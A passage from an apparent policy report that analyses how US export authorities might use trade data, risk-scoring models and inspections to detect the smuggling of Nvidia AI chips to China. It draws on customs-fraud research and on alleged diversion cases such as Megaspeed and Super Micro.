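Ownership records are scattered across company registers, property records, tax filings and court documents in many countries. CSIS wanted BIS to collect and combine them, but combined records can still leave it unclear whether a company's owners have ties to China. C4ADS investigated the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports describe as South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It concluded that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. An automatic check on a small new company is unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion than a dedicated investigation of such a prominent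 one.

BIS depends on other governments to monitor exports from third countries. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune (2025)). Later that year, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips out of the country. The permits create a new record of these shipments. They also make enforcement easier, because a missing permit is an offence that an officer can prove at the airport without knowing who the final user is.

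Trade data can reveal some diverted chips. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the trade data or other documents named explicitly, so these declarations described the goods accurately. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only a few hundred chips at the prices above. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

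Chips sometimes travel on from Hong Kong too. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identified several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia.

### Comparing the two sides of a border

The mirror analysis that Tchila and colleagues applied to Togo's trade comes down to a single subtraction:

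gap = imports recorded by the destination − exports recorded by the origin

In duty fraud, the importer is the one with a reason to lie, so recorded imports tend to fall below recorded exports. Chip smuggling usually has the opposite effect. An exporter in Malaysia who lacks a permit has to hide the shipment, but selling restricted US chips is legal inside China, so the importer there can often declare them correctly. Juniewicz found a gap in this direction, with China's recorded imports more than six times Malaysia's recorded exports.

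Gaps also have innocent causes.

| Innocent cause | Could it explain a $3.2 billion gap? |
|---|---|
| Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not | No. Even a 10 per cent difference on $0.6 billion is only $60 million |
| Goods leave in one year and arrive in the next | Probably not, over two full years |
| The importer's country records where the goods were made, and the exporter's country records their next stop | Possibly. A Malaysian-made server sold through Hong Kong would count as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong but a Chinese import from Malaysia |
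| Export statistics leave out goods in transit or in free-trade zones | Possibly |
| The two countries put the same goods under different codes | Possibly, if Malaysian exporters file servers as computer parts |

The third cause deserves attention because Malaysia makes servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's newer capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Some of what China imports from Malaysia may therefore be lawful servers without restricted chips. An analyst can test this by including Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and its exports under neighbouring codes, then checking how much of the gap remains.

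If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the largest alleged smuggling case, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips. The true number could be lower because some of the servers may be lawful and smuggled chips often sell at a premium. It could also be higher because mirror analysis misses any chips that the importer also disguises. China restricted imports of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, which gave some importers there a reason to disguise their shipments.

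A rise in imports is weaker evidence of diversion than a mismatch. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports Taiwanese data, taken from a post on X, showing $6.45 billion of graphics processors going to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. The figures led to speculation about smuggling, but companies were building data centres in Malaysia at the time, and buyers may have hurried to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025.

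The larger problem for risk targeting is that mirror analysis works on totals. It could justify closer inspection of everything that leaves Malaysia for China or Hong Kong, much as the November 2026 rule treats whole countries as risky. Finding individual shipments would require matching Malaysian export declarations with Chinese import declarations, which China has little reason to supply. The missing $3.2 billion is also, by definition, absent from the Malaysian records of server exports to China, so a model that scored only those records could not detect it.

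Mirror analysis cannot detect diversion when the export and import declarations are both correct. If a Malaysian exporter obtained a permit by naming a false end user in Hong Kong, and then declared the servers correctly, the two countries' figures would match.

### Few confirmed cases, and not typical ones

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 12 alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains for China. The cases come from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025 and involve about 157,000 chips, with two cases accounting for about 130,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

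A model trained on the 12 smuggling cases might learn only the habits of two companies, whereas DATE learned from tens of thousands of fraudulent declarations.

The cases are also unrepresentative because each involves a scheme that investigators or journalists eventually uncovered. Some of these schemes worked for a long time, so they do provide some evidence about successful methods. But smugglers who boast to reporters, or whose accomplices keep incriminating messages, are more likely to end up in the training data, so a model would learn from the kind of smuggler who gets caught.

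The lawful examples are no more reliable, because for AI servers "lawful" would mostly mean that nobody has discovered a problem yet. Even a site visit may lead an official to label a dishonest buyer as lawful. CNAS describes a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold about 2,400 H100s long enough to fool Nvidia's inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

### How checking only the likeliest cases can mislead a model

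An agency could collect more labels by inspecting more shipments, but its choice of shipments affects what the model can learn. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines this problem for insurers, who, like customs agencies, tend to investigate only the cases with the highest predicted risk.

In their main simulation, each claim has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, which range from 0 to 1. The probability of fraud is

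Pr(fraud) = g(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two characteristics and g is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The true weights are both 1, but the model starts with a guess of 2 and 1. It chooses a claim, learns whether it was fraudulent, updates its weights and chooses again, 1,000 times.

When the model always chose the claim most likely to be fraudulent, it picked one with both characteristics at their maximum every time. It could learn only the sum of the two weights from those claims. The true weights were 1 and 1, which make 88 per cent of such claims fraudulent, but weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit that result equally well. With those wrong weights, the model would estimate an 82 per cent risk of fraud for a claim with only the first characteristic, when the true risk is 73 per cent. Across 50 runs, the estimates settled on wrong values. The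 insurer would have had no obvious reason for concern, because nearly nine in ten of its investigations would have found fraud.

Suppose BIS checked only buyers that were both newly founded and near a free-trade zone. It might find plenty of diversion without learning which feature mattered, so it would misjudge buyers with only one of them.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with the chance of selection proportional to predicted risk. In the same simulation, this method recovered the true weights. But if 10 shipments each had a predicted risk of 20 per cent and 990 others had 0.1 per cent, the first inspection would go to one of the ten risky shipments only about two-thirds of the time, so its expected success rate would fall from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. In return, the agency would learn something about the 990 shipments it would otherwise ignore.

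A second simulation compared this method with Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing learning against immediate results. The Thompson sampling model divided claims into 50 groups and estimated each group's fraud rate separately. It soon learned the rates of the high-risk groups but estimated those of the low-risk groups poorly because it rarely sampled them. That weakness would matter for AI hardware if most lawful-looking shipments carry a small but real risk.

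These results assume that the model has the right mathematical form, the pattern of fraud stays fixed, one claim's outcome does not depend on earlier claims, claims of every needed type are always available, and investigations reveal the truth. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that learning succeeds if the investigated claims vary enough for the model to separate the effects of different characteristics. Their simulations support this.

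Chip diversion would violate most of these assumptions. Shipments within one network depend on each other, smugglers change their methods, and an inspection may not reveal the final user. The first simulation also made fraud far too common, since even the least suspicious claim had a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent. In the second, the lowest chance was about 0.25 per cent, which is more realistic, but the model had only one weight to learn. The warning about always checking the most likely cases is still convincing, because a model cannot separate two causes that always appear together in its data. The evidence that proportional sampling would solve the problem for chips is much weaker.

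The labels BIS already has pose a further problem. The mathematics works if investigators choose whom to visit based on recorded data, but they also act on unrecorded tips and instincts. Suppose two buyers have identical records, and investigators visit one because an informant named it. Finding diversion there is little evidence that the other buyer is diverting chips too. A model trained on such visits would overestimate the risk of similar companies.

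### Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Published estimates of smuggling are large and very uncertain. CNAS estimates that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and adds up the results.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, vendors in China sell chips that shell companies bought abroad. CNAS assumed 38 to 150 vendors, based on online listings and press reports, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and South-East Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. CNAS gave a 75 per cent chance that only the first route was in use, a 20 per cent chance that both were, and a 5 per cent chance that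 its whole framework was wrong. It expects the model to understate how hard smuggling is, because the model concentrates on ways that smuggling could succeed.

Epoch AI's newer estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two calculations. The first starts with the alleged diversions, reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and then scales them up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by their sales, as CNAS did, and adds chips that bypass these vendors. The first gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two), and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total compute.

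The newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate by extending the CNAS figure into 2025. The table counts physical chips, using Epoch AI's published comparison.

| Source | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

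The agreement between these three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they all depend partly on the same press reports. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about vendors. The Malaysian trade gap is more independent evidence because it comes from customs statistics, although Juniewicz also wrote the Epoch AI estimate. It supports the view that billions of dollars' worth of chips are smuggled, but it covers only one route, so it cannot narrow the estimate of the total much.

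The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of known diversion really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

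Subtracting China's lawful supply from its total compute would avoid this guess, but nobody outside China has a reliable total. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the available figures on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how companies are getting around its controls, the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers verify their buyers' identities.

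### Why the base rate matters

These estimates give a very rough base rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent elsewhere. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3 per cent of the world's compute was smuggled. If all the smuggled compute first went to countries in that last group, they received about 21 per cent of the world's compute and lost 3, so about 14 per cent of what they received was diverted. The ends of Epoch AI's range give about 7 and 29 per cent.

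A score with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of about 54 per cent at the low end and 87 per cent at the high end, compared with 13.9 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent. However, the calculation combines figures from slightly different periods and is based on compute, not shipments. If a few very large orders account for most smuggling, the share of shipments that are illicit could be far lower, and officers would face many more false alarms.

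The uncertainty is even more damaging when an agency tries to measure its own performance. Suppose BIS had identified 30,000 of the chips smuggled in 2025. Its recall would be 27 per cent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 4 per cent at the high end. For the $10 million sale considered earlier, a fine of twice the value deters a smuggler only if the chance of detection and payment is above 25 per cent. BIS could not tell from its count alone whether it had passed that threshold or fallen far short.

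BIS also cannot use Epoch AI's detection rate to fill the gap, because Epoch assumed that rate to produce its estimate. Changes in seizures over time are just as hard to interpret. If seizures fell by half next year, smugglers might have given up or found a route that nobody was watching.

### What company and bank records could add

Supporters of analytics can reply that much of the missing information exists outside customs, since Nvidia and the server makers know what they sold and to whom. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* reports that the manufacturer said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia. Matching a server found in China to its maker's sales records could give BIS a confirmed case of diversion and the name of the first buyer.

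Outsiders can learn little about diverted chips from published accounts. Nvidia does not consistently report sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI has to estimate them from revenue. Nvidia's revenue by country can also mislead, because it follows the customer's billing address and companies often pay through Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. CNAS nevertheless treats Singapore's 18 per cent share of that revenue as a sign of diversion. BIS could ask for delivery records, but these become less useful after the first sale. CNAS says existing law encourages exporters to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips.

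It proposes a reporting rule to address this. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items within three months, in a transaction involving a foreign party or place, would have to send BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's details by the end of the following month. BIS could then connect the March and June shipments that appear separately in customs records. The threshold may be too high, because if BIS counted a server as one item, a reseller could move 100 eight-chip servers every three months without reporting any of them. A smuggler could also ignore the rule, but that would itself be an offence that BIS could pursue.

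Sales records are more useful when someone can compare them with a physical count. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. This is a kind of mirror analysis for one company. The missing 50,000 might be in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have been smuggled. But unlike national trade statistics, such a gap gives investigators a specific company to question and a specific discrepancy to ask about.

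Bank reports could show whose money paid for a shipment. If a Malaysian start-up bought $50 million of servers with money that arrived from a Chinese technology company a week earlier, that would be a better warning than anything on the declaration. Chung's proposal to bring Treasury data into BIS would make such checks easier. The checks would work less well if the buyer and the funder used banks that do not report to the United States, or split the payment among several companies.

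Insiders might be the best source of new labels. CNAS recommends paying people who report export violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for violations of securities law. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people and received tips from at least 130 countries. An employee of a front company can reveal where the servers went, which can't be learned from trade records. Cases found through tips would still be a biased sample, since some networks have more disgruntled employees than others, but they would include schemes that inspections would probably miss.

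### Sharing fraud patterns between countries

Customs agencies could also pool what they know, but most are reluctant to share declarations, which contain companies' prices and trading partners. In *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, Park, Kim and Cha (2022) tested a way to share fraud patterns without the raw records. They used more than 8 million import declarations from four unnamed countries, where officers had inspected everything.

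The country offering help selects the 5 per cent of its declarations that look most like fraud and removes names and detailed descriptions from them. It trains a neural network to place fraudulent declarations near each other and away from lawful ones. It groups the fraudulent and lawful declarations into 500 clusters each, and shares only the trained network and the centre of each cluster, called a prototype. The country receiving help compares its own declarations with the prototypes, gives more weight to the most similar ones, and retrains the network on whatever labels it has.

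Park and colleagues hid 99 per cent of the receiving country's labels to imitate a country with few inspections. The table shows the share of recoverable duty that officers would have collected by inspecting 5 per cent of declarations.

| Receiving country | Own labels only | With help from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| M | 5% | 54% |
| C | 9% | 23% |
| N | 18% | 74% |
| T | 15% | 33% |

The gains are large, between 2 and 12 times, though each country's test covered only one month. The prototypes contributed little to the improvement. In country M, the shared network achieved 52 per cent without prototypes, and adding those from three countries raised this to 54 per cent. Sharing also has risks. When the researchers transferred a simpler model from country N to country C without the new training method, the duty collected in C fell from 9 to 3 per cent, because patterns that held in one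 country were misleading in the other.

Park and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to identify individual trades from the prototypes. They support this by showing that suspicious declarations differ from normal ones, but they did not try to reconstruct any records. A government worried about trade secrets would probably want someone to try that first.

The method lacks the data it needs to detect chip diversion, because it transfers knowledge from a country with many confirmed cases to one with few, and no country has many confirmed cases of diverted AI chips. Pooling cases from Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States would still help, but the total would remain small. The privacy protection would also remove some of the most useful evidence. A model can detect an undervalued television without the importer's name, because the shipment looks much the same whoever imports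 it. But to recognise a diverted server, officials in Malaysia may need to know that the buyer shares a director with a company that officials in Singapore are already investigating.

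## How smugglers adapt and whether models can keep up

A risk model learns from past shipments, so it gets worse when new shipments stop resembling them. Some of this change, known as concept drift, has nothing to do with enforcement. Kim and colleagues describe an African country that in 2015 imported products with HS codes beginning 620 mainly from two countries. From 2017, a third country was the main source. A model trained on the 2015 records could have flagged that ordinary trade as suspicious. Trade in AI hardware changes in the same way when Nvidia releases a new chip or a manufacturer moves server assembly to Malaysia.

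Other changes are deliberate, because a smuggler who loses a shipment has a reason to make the next one look different. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) call this adversarial drift in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda by staff at Booking.com. They expect it to be gradual, because fraudsters do more of what works and less of what fails, whereas a change to a website usually alters the data suddenly. Fraudsters also sometimes retry old methods to see whether the defences still catch them.

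Retraining on recent data can often correct for ordinary drift. Deliberate adaptation is harder to correct because smugglers shift their trade towards whatever the retrained model checks least. Researchers also have little insight into how fraudsters respond to detection, as Tax and colleagues acknowledge.

### A model that chose its own training data

The simulation by Kim and colleagues, first released in 2020 and revised in 2022, shows how a model can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. It used records from three unnamed African countries where officers had inspected nearly every import. The model started with one month of labelled declarations and then followed the weekly cycle described earlier, trained only on the results of the inspections it selected. The inspection rate fell by 10 percentage points a week, from 100 to 10 per cent, and stayed at 10 per cent for years.

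One version inspected only the declarations that DATE ranked as most suspicious. Another used DATE to choose 90 per cent of the inspections and chose the remaining 10 per cent at random. The table shows how much extra duty each version collected, as a share of what a perfect ranking would have collected with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Illicit share of imports | DATE alone | DATE with 10% random |
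|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random inspections in country T covered only 1 per cent of imports, so they could not have brought in much duty directly. They helped by giving DATE examples of kinds of fraud that it would not otherwise have flagged.

In country T, DATE did worse without exploratory inspections. Over five years, DATE alone inspected goods from only 1,392 of about 133,000 importers, while the exploratory inspections in the mixed version reached 8,744. DATE alone also chose about 255,000 items that the mixed version left out, and only 5.9 per cent of these were illicit, a lower rate than officers would have found by picking items at random. Overall, about 12 per cent of inspections found fraud with DATE alone, compared with 28 per cent with the mixed version.

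Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to concept drift, but the narrow choice of importers probably contributed too. In the GraphFC tests described earlier, DATE lost almost no precision in country C when the researchers hid 95 per cent of the labels at random. Country C is probably country T, since both have an illicit share of 8.16 per cent. If so, DATE could stay precise there with few labels, as long as they came from a representative sample. The two studies used different measures and test periods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

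Exploration methods that chose uncertain and varied items instead of random ones added little, raising the result in country T from 56.7 to at most 57.7 per cent. After 120 weeks, the best share of inspections to devote to exploration was 1 per cent in country M and 30 per cent in country T, and an agency could not easily know in advance which country it resembled.

None of this measures deliberate adaptation, because the simulation replays old records. One importer in country T made 59 transactions between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, but the model selected none of the 59 for inspection. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and DATE caught later ones. The importer in the replay could not react to being caught. In practice, an importer might have changed methods after the first penalty, or might have cheated more from the start on learning that officers now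 opened only a tenth of shipments.

Exploration would also give a model far fewer cases to learn from for chips than it did in country T, where it found about nine frauds a week. Suppose BIS devoted all of its 1,840 annual end-use checks to AI servers and chose the buyers for 10 per cent of those checks at random. If 1 in 200 shipments were diverted, the 184 random checks would find about one case a year.

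### How traders reacted to real enforcement

The Philippines provides better evidence of adaptation. In the late 1980s its government paid private inspectors to check the value and classification of imports before they left certain countries. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, and importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

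In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) found that shipments from the inspected countries declared at between $500 and $2,500 became much more common as soon as the limit fell to $2,500. They became less common just as quickly when the limit fell again. Imports from other countries, which needed no inspection, showed neither change.

Many importers seem to have moved to another exempt route. Factories in export processing zones could import materials without duty or inspection, and local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. The table compares the periods before and after both changes.

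| Share of imports by value | Inspected countries, before | Inspected countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Yang estimates that, after allowing for the trend in other countries, the reform reduced shipments in the targeted range by 1.7 per cent of imports and increased shipments to the zones by 2.7 per cent. The data are consistent with no change in total duty avoidance, or with a modest rise or fall. Some firms may have moved into the zones and saved duty legally, but Yang could not observe every way of avoiding duty, so the true displacement may have been larger. He estimates that the government lost $36.8 million over 15 months because the extra inspection fees and lost duties exceeded the gains.

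The shift was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. Yang explains this with a simple model in which an importer chooses what share of its goods to smuggle:

net gain = Ts − γs² − F

Here T is the duty owed on all the goods, s is the share smuggled, γ sets how quickly the risks and costs rise with that share, and F is the fixed cost of setting up the method. The best share for the smuggler is T ÷ 2γ, which gives a net gain of T² ÷ 4γ − F.

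Suppose method A has a γ of $100,000 and costs $5,000 to set up, while method B has a γ of $50,000 and costs $40,000 to set up. New enforcement against method A then doubles its γ to $200,000.

| Best possible net gain | Importer owing $50,000 | Importer owing $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, before enforcement | $1,250 | $20,000 |
| Method A, after enforcement | −$1,875 | $7,500 |
| Method B | −$27,500 | $10,000 |

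Both importers start with method A, with the smaller one smuggling a quarter of its goods and the larger one half. When enforcement against method A tightens, the smaller importer stops smuggling. The larger one switches to method B and smuggles everything, because method B costs less to expand once it is in place. Enforcement against one method can therefore stop small smugglers but lead large ones to smuggle more.

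Chip diverters more closely resemble the larger importer, since a single order of servers can be worth millions of dollars. The November 2026 export rule is also selective, like the Philippine reform. It adds licence requirements for five named countries and exempts some buyers with US parents. Yang's results are a reason to watch shipments to neighbouring countries and exempt buyers. BIS could use his method to compare the change in exports after the rule with the change in exports to similar countries that the rule does not cover. An increase elsewhere would not prove diversion, because lawful buyers may also shift their orders to avoid licensing delays.

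Traders also change what they declare when the reward changes. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, for 1998. For each additional percentage point of Chinese tax, the gap was about 3 per cent larger. The gap was also larger when similar products had lower tax rates. After allowing for goods moving between categories, Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities, which suggests that many importers declared the full quantity but in a lower-taxed category.

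Furniture is a clear example. In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates within a narrow furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in the records was 64 per cent larger for the products with the highest rates. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, the difference in the gap shrank to about 3 per cent.

This was a reaction to taxes, not to inspections. The figures are noisy, because Chinese customs sometimes recorded goods that had passed through Hong Kong as coming from there. But the study suggests that a product code is easy to change when a similar code brings an advantage. For AI servers, which usually carry no duty, the advantage would be avoiding a licence requirement or an officer's attention.

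### When it pays to look harmless

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. People who know or can guess which features a model uses will alter them when a better score is worth the effort and expense. A feature that predicted diversion well in old data can become useless once smugglers know the model uses it.

Suppose a smuggler can buy servers for $5 million and sell them for $10 million, but loses the $5 million if officials stop the shipment. The model treats a certain signal as evidence of an honest buyer. Officials stop 70 per cent of illicit shipments without the signal and 10 per cent of those with it. Without the signal, the smuggler would lose $2 million on average (0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $5 million). With it, the smuggler would make $4 million on average, before the cost of faking the signal.

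| | No signal | Signal that costs $50,000 to fake | Signal that costs $7 million to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that officials stop the shipment | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected result before faking cost | −$2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected result after faking cost | −$2 million | $3.95 million | −$3 million |

The cheap signal might be a well-written end-use statement. The smuggler fakes it, ships the servers and expects to make almost $4 million. The expensive signal might be a working data centre that officials have visited. Faking one would cost the smuggler more than it would earn, and shipping without one would also lose money, so the smuggler is better off giving up. An honest data centre company already has the building and pays nothing extra to show it.

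The deterrent weakens if the smuggler can reuse the signal. Five orders through the same data centre would bring in an expected $20 million, or $13 million after the $7 million cost. A government that wanted the chips for its own use might also pay more than their resale value.

Online retailers already design systems for this kind of behaviour. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes one that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. Fraudsters "poke" around for weaknesses, the paper observes, and fraud can then gather just below the level of risk and order value that would trigger an investigation. The Philippine importers similarly stayed below a published threshold by declaring goods at just under $5,000.

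FraudFox combines the scores of several risk models and adjusts the weight of each as new labels arrive. Labels from orders close to the boundary count for more, according to the formula

weight = βe^(−αD)

where D is an order's distance from the boundary, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses. If β is 1 and α is 2, an order on the boundary has a weight of 1, and an order at a distance of 1 has a weight of about 0.14. The system also gradually forgets old cases. Butler and colleagues report lower fraud losses with FraudFox than without it.

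An export-control agency could copy the formula, but it would not have the same supply of labels. A retailer learns about many of the frauds it let through because card issuers report them. No defrauded customer reports a diverted server, since the seller has been paid and the final buyer has the machine, so the agency may never hear about the shipments that passed just below its threshold.

### Insiders who can get round the rule

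Smugglers don't need to work out how a system selects shipments if someone inside customs will help them. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where software was supposed to assign declarations to inspectors at random, allowing for how fast each inspector worked. The study looked for brokers whose declarations reached particular inspectors far more often than chance would explain.

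About 10 per cent of declarations fitted this pattern. They had more signs of tax evasion than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they argue that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to choose the inspector. They estimate that the port would have collected 3 per cent more tax without the scheme. Two inspectors typically accounted for more than half of the loss in any six-month period.

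In November 2017 customs handed the random assignment to GasyNet, an outside company. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but within months customs IT staff were withholding declarations from GasyNet to get round the new system. They withheld 7.2 per cent of declarations, which went disproportionately to the same inspectors the brokers had favoured before. GasyNet uncovered this by comparing the declarations it had received with the full list customs had cleared.

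This kind of corruption would also damage a machine learning model, because the model would learn from the false labels. Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem. The most corrupt inspectors in Toamasina collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments.

Better risk information does not fully overcome inspectors' incentives to take bribes. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* describes a 14-week randomised trial in Madagascar in which analysts gave inspectors detailed comments on some high-risk declarations. Where inspectors had no outside valuation advice, the comments raised the share of declarations reported as fraudulent by 3.1 percentage points. The effect on tax collection was smaller for declarations with the most tax at stake, where a bribe could be largest. Telling inspectors that managers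 would review certain declarations led to more scanning but no more detected fraud. The trial coincided with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new managers who would not follow up.

These percentages come from a port where about 16 inspectors controlled a large part of the country's revenue and few expected punishment for misconduct, so they provide little evidence of how common corruption is elsewhere. But AI servers pass through several countries' customs, and a single order may be valuable enough for smugglers to afford a large bribe. Any agency that shares risk scores with its partners also increases the number of people who could leak them.

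### Countermeasures and their limits

Random inspection is the only one of the usual defences that still works when smugglers know the model perfectly. If an agency inspects 1 per cent of shipments at random, the chance that officers will open at least one of a smuggler's shipments is 1 per cent for a single large order, about 10 per cent for 10 shipments and about 40 per cent for 50. The smuggler in the example above, who stood to gain or lose $5 million, would expect to lose money only if the chance were above 50 per cent. For correctly declared servers, the random check would have to be a visit to the buyer.

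In the African simulation, DATE did no worse in any country after giving up a tenth of its inspections to random checks. These checks could be a greater burden for BIS, which has few officers to make them and would rarely find anything. The selection also has to be truly random. The Toamasina case suggests that someone outside the agency should draw the sample and compare it with a complete list of shipments.

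Secrecy makes a model harder for smugglers to study, and the researchers who ran the Madagascar trial consider it essential in risk analysis. Its effect tends to fade, because smugglers learn something about the rule each time officials stop one shipment and release another. Geourjon and colleagues found that customs agencies in developing countries seldom updated their selection rules, which gave fraudsters time to adjust. Some rules cannot be secret, since exporters have to know which chips and destinations require a licence, and secrecy does not protect against insiders.

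An agency can instead rely on features that are hard to fake. The Chinese furniture figures suggest that product codes are a poor choice. A company's trading history, the source of its money and its data centre's electricity use would probably be better, because changing them takes time, money or other people's cooperation. However, a model that flags companies with short histories will also flag many honest start-ups. Smugglers can also acquire some hard-to-fake features temporarily. In the CNAS account, a broker rented data centre space for long enough to satisfy inspectors and did not have to build anything.

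Frequent retraining helps only if new labels arrive quickly. Tax and colleagues point out that large online companies have the computing power to retrain every day, but that reports of fraud can take weeks to reach them. In a diversion case, the delay may be years. If a network replaced its front company every six months and investigators took 18 months to confirm a case, the network would have changed companies three times by the time the label arrived. Retraining every week would not shorten that delay, though the label might still help if the network had kept the same directors or bank.

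Until labels arrive, an agency can watch for changes in shipments, such as a sudden rise in orders from new companies. This would miss a smuggler who kept sending the same kind of shipment but to a different final user. It would also raise false alarms whenever lawful trade changed, such as when a country started building data centres.

People can sometimes react faster than a model. When fraud investigators at online companies spot a new kind of attack, they write a temporary rule and rely on it until the model has enough examples to learn the pattern. An export-control analyst who learned of a new diversion method from an informant could write a rule the same day. Tax and colleagues warn that such rules can stop working soon after investigators add them, so the agency would need someone to keep testing them and remove those that no longer find anything.

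## Whether scoring would have exposed the known chip-smuggling schemes

A risk score might have flagged several of the known chip-smuggling schemes, but probably not the largest. Since August 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described at least six schemes in enough detail to compare the trade records with what investigators later found. In one US case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty. The other US accounts come from charges that were unproven when announced, and the Taiwanese account comes from an indictment.

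### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered the servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its own facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025.

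The US filing for the first leg would probably have shown a well-known American manufacturer sending its own product to its own site. The second leg would appear in Taiwanese records. Smugglers disguised the goods only on the last leg, which began in a country not named in the charges.

Volume was the best available signal. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of US-assembled servers allegedly went to China through Company-1. Over three weeks, that is $170 million a week, about seven times Company-1's average for the two years. But lawful imports may also have been rising ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the surge would have stood out less at the time than it does now.

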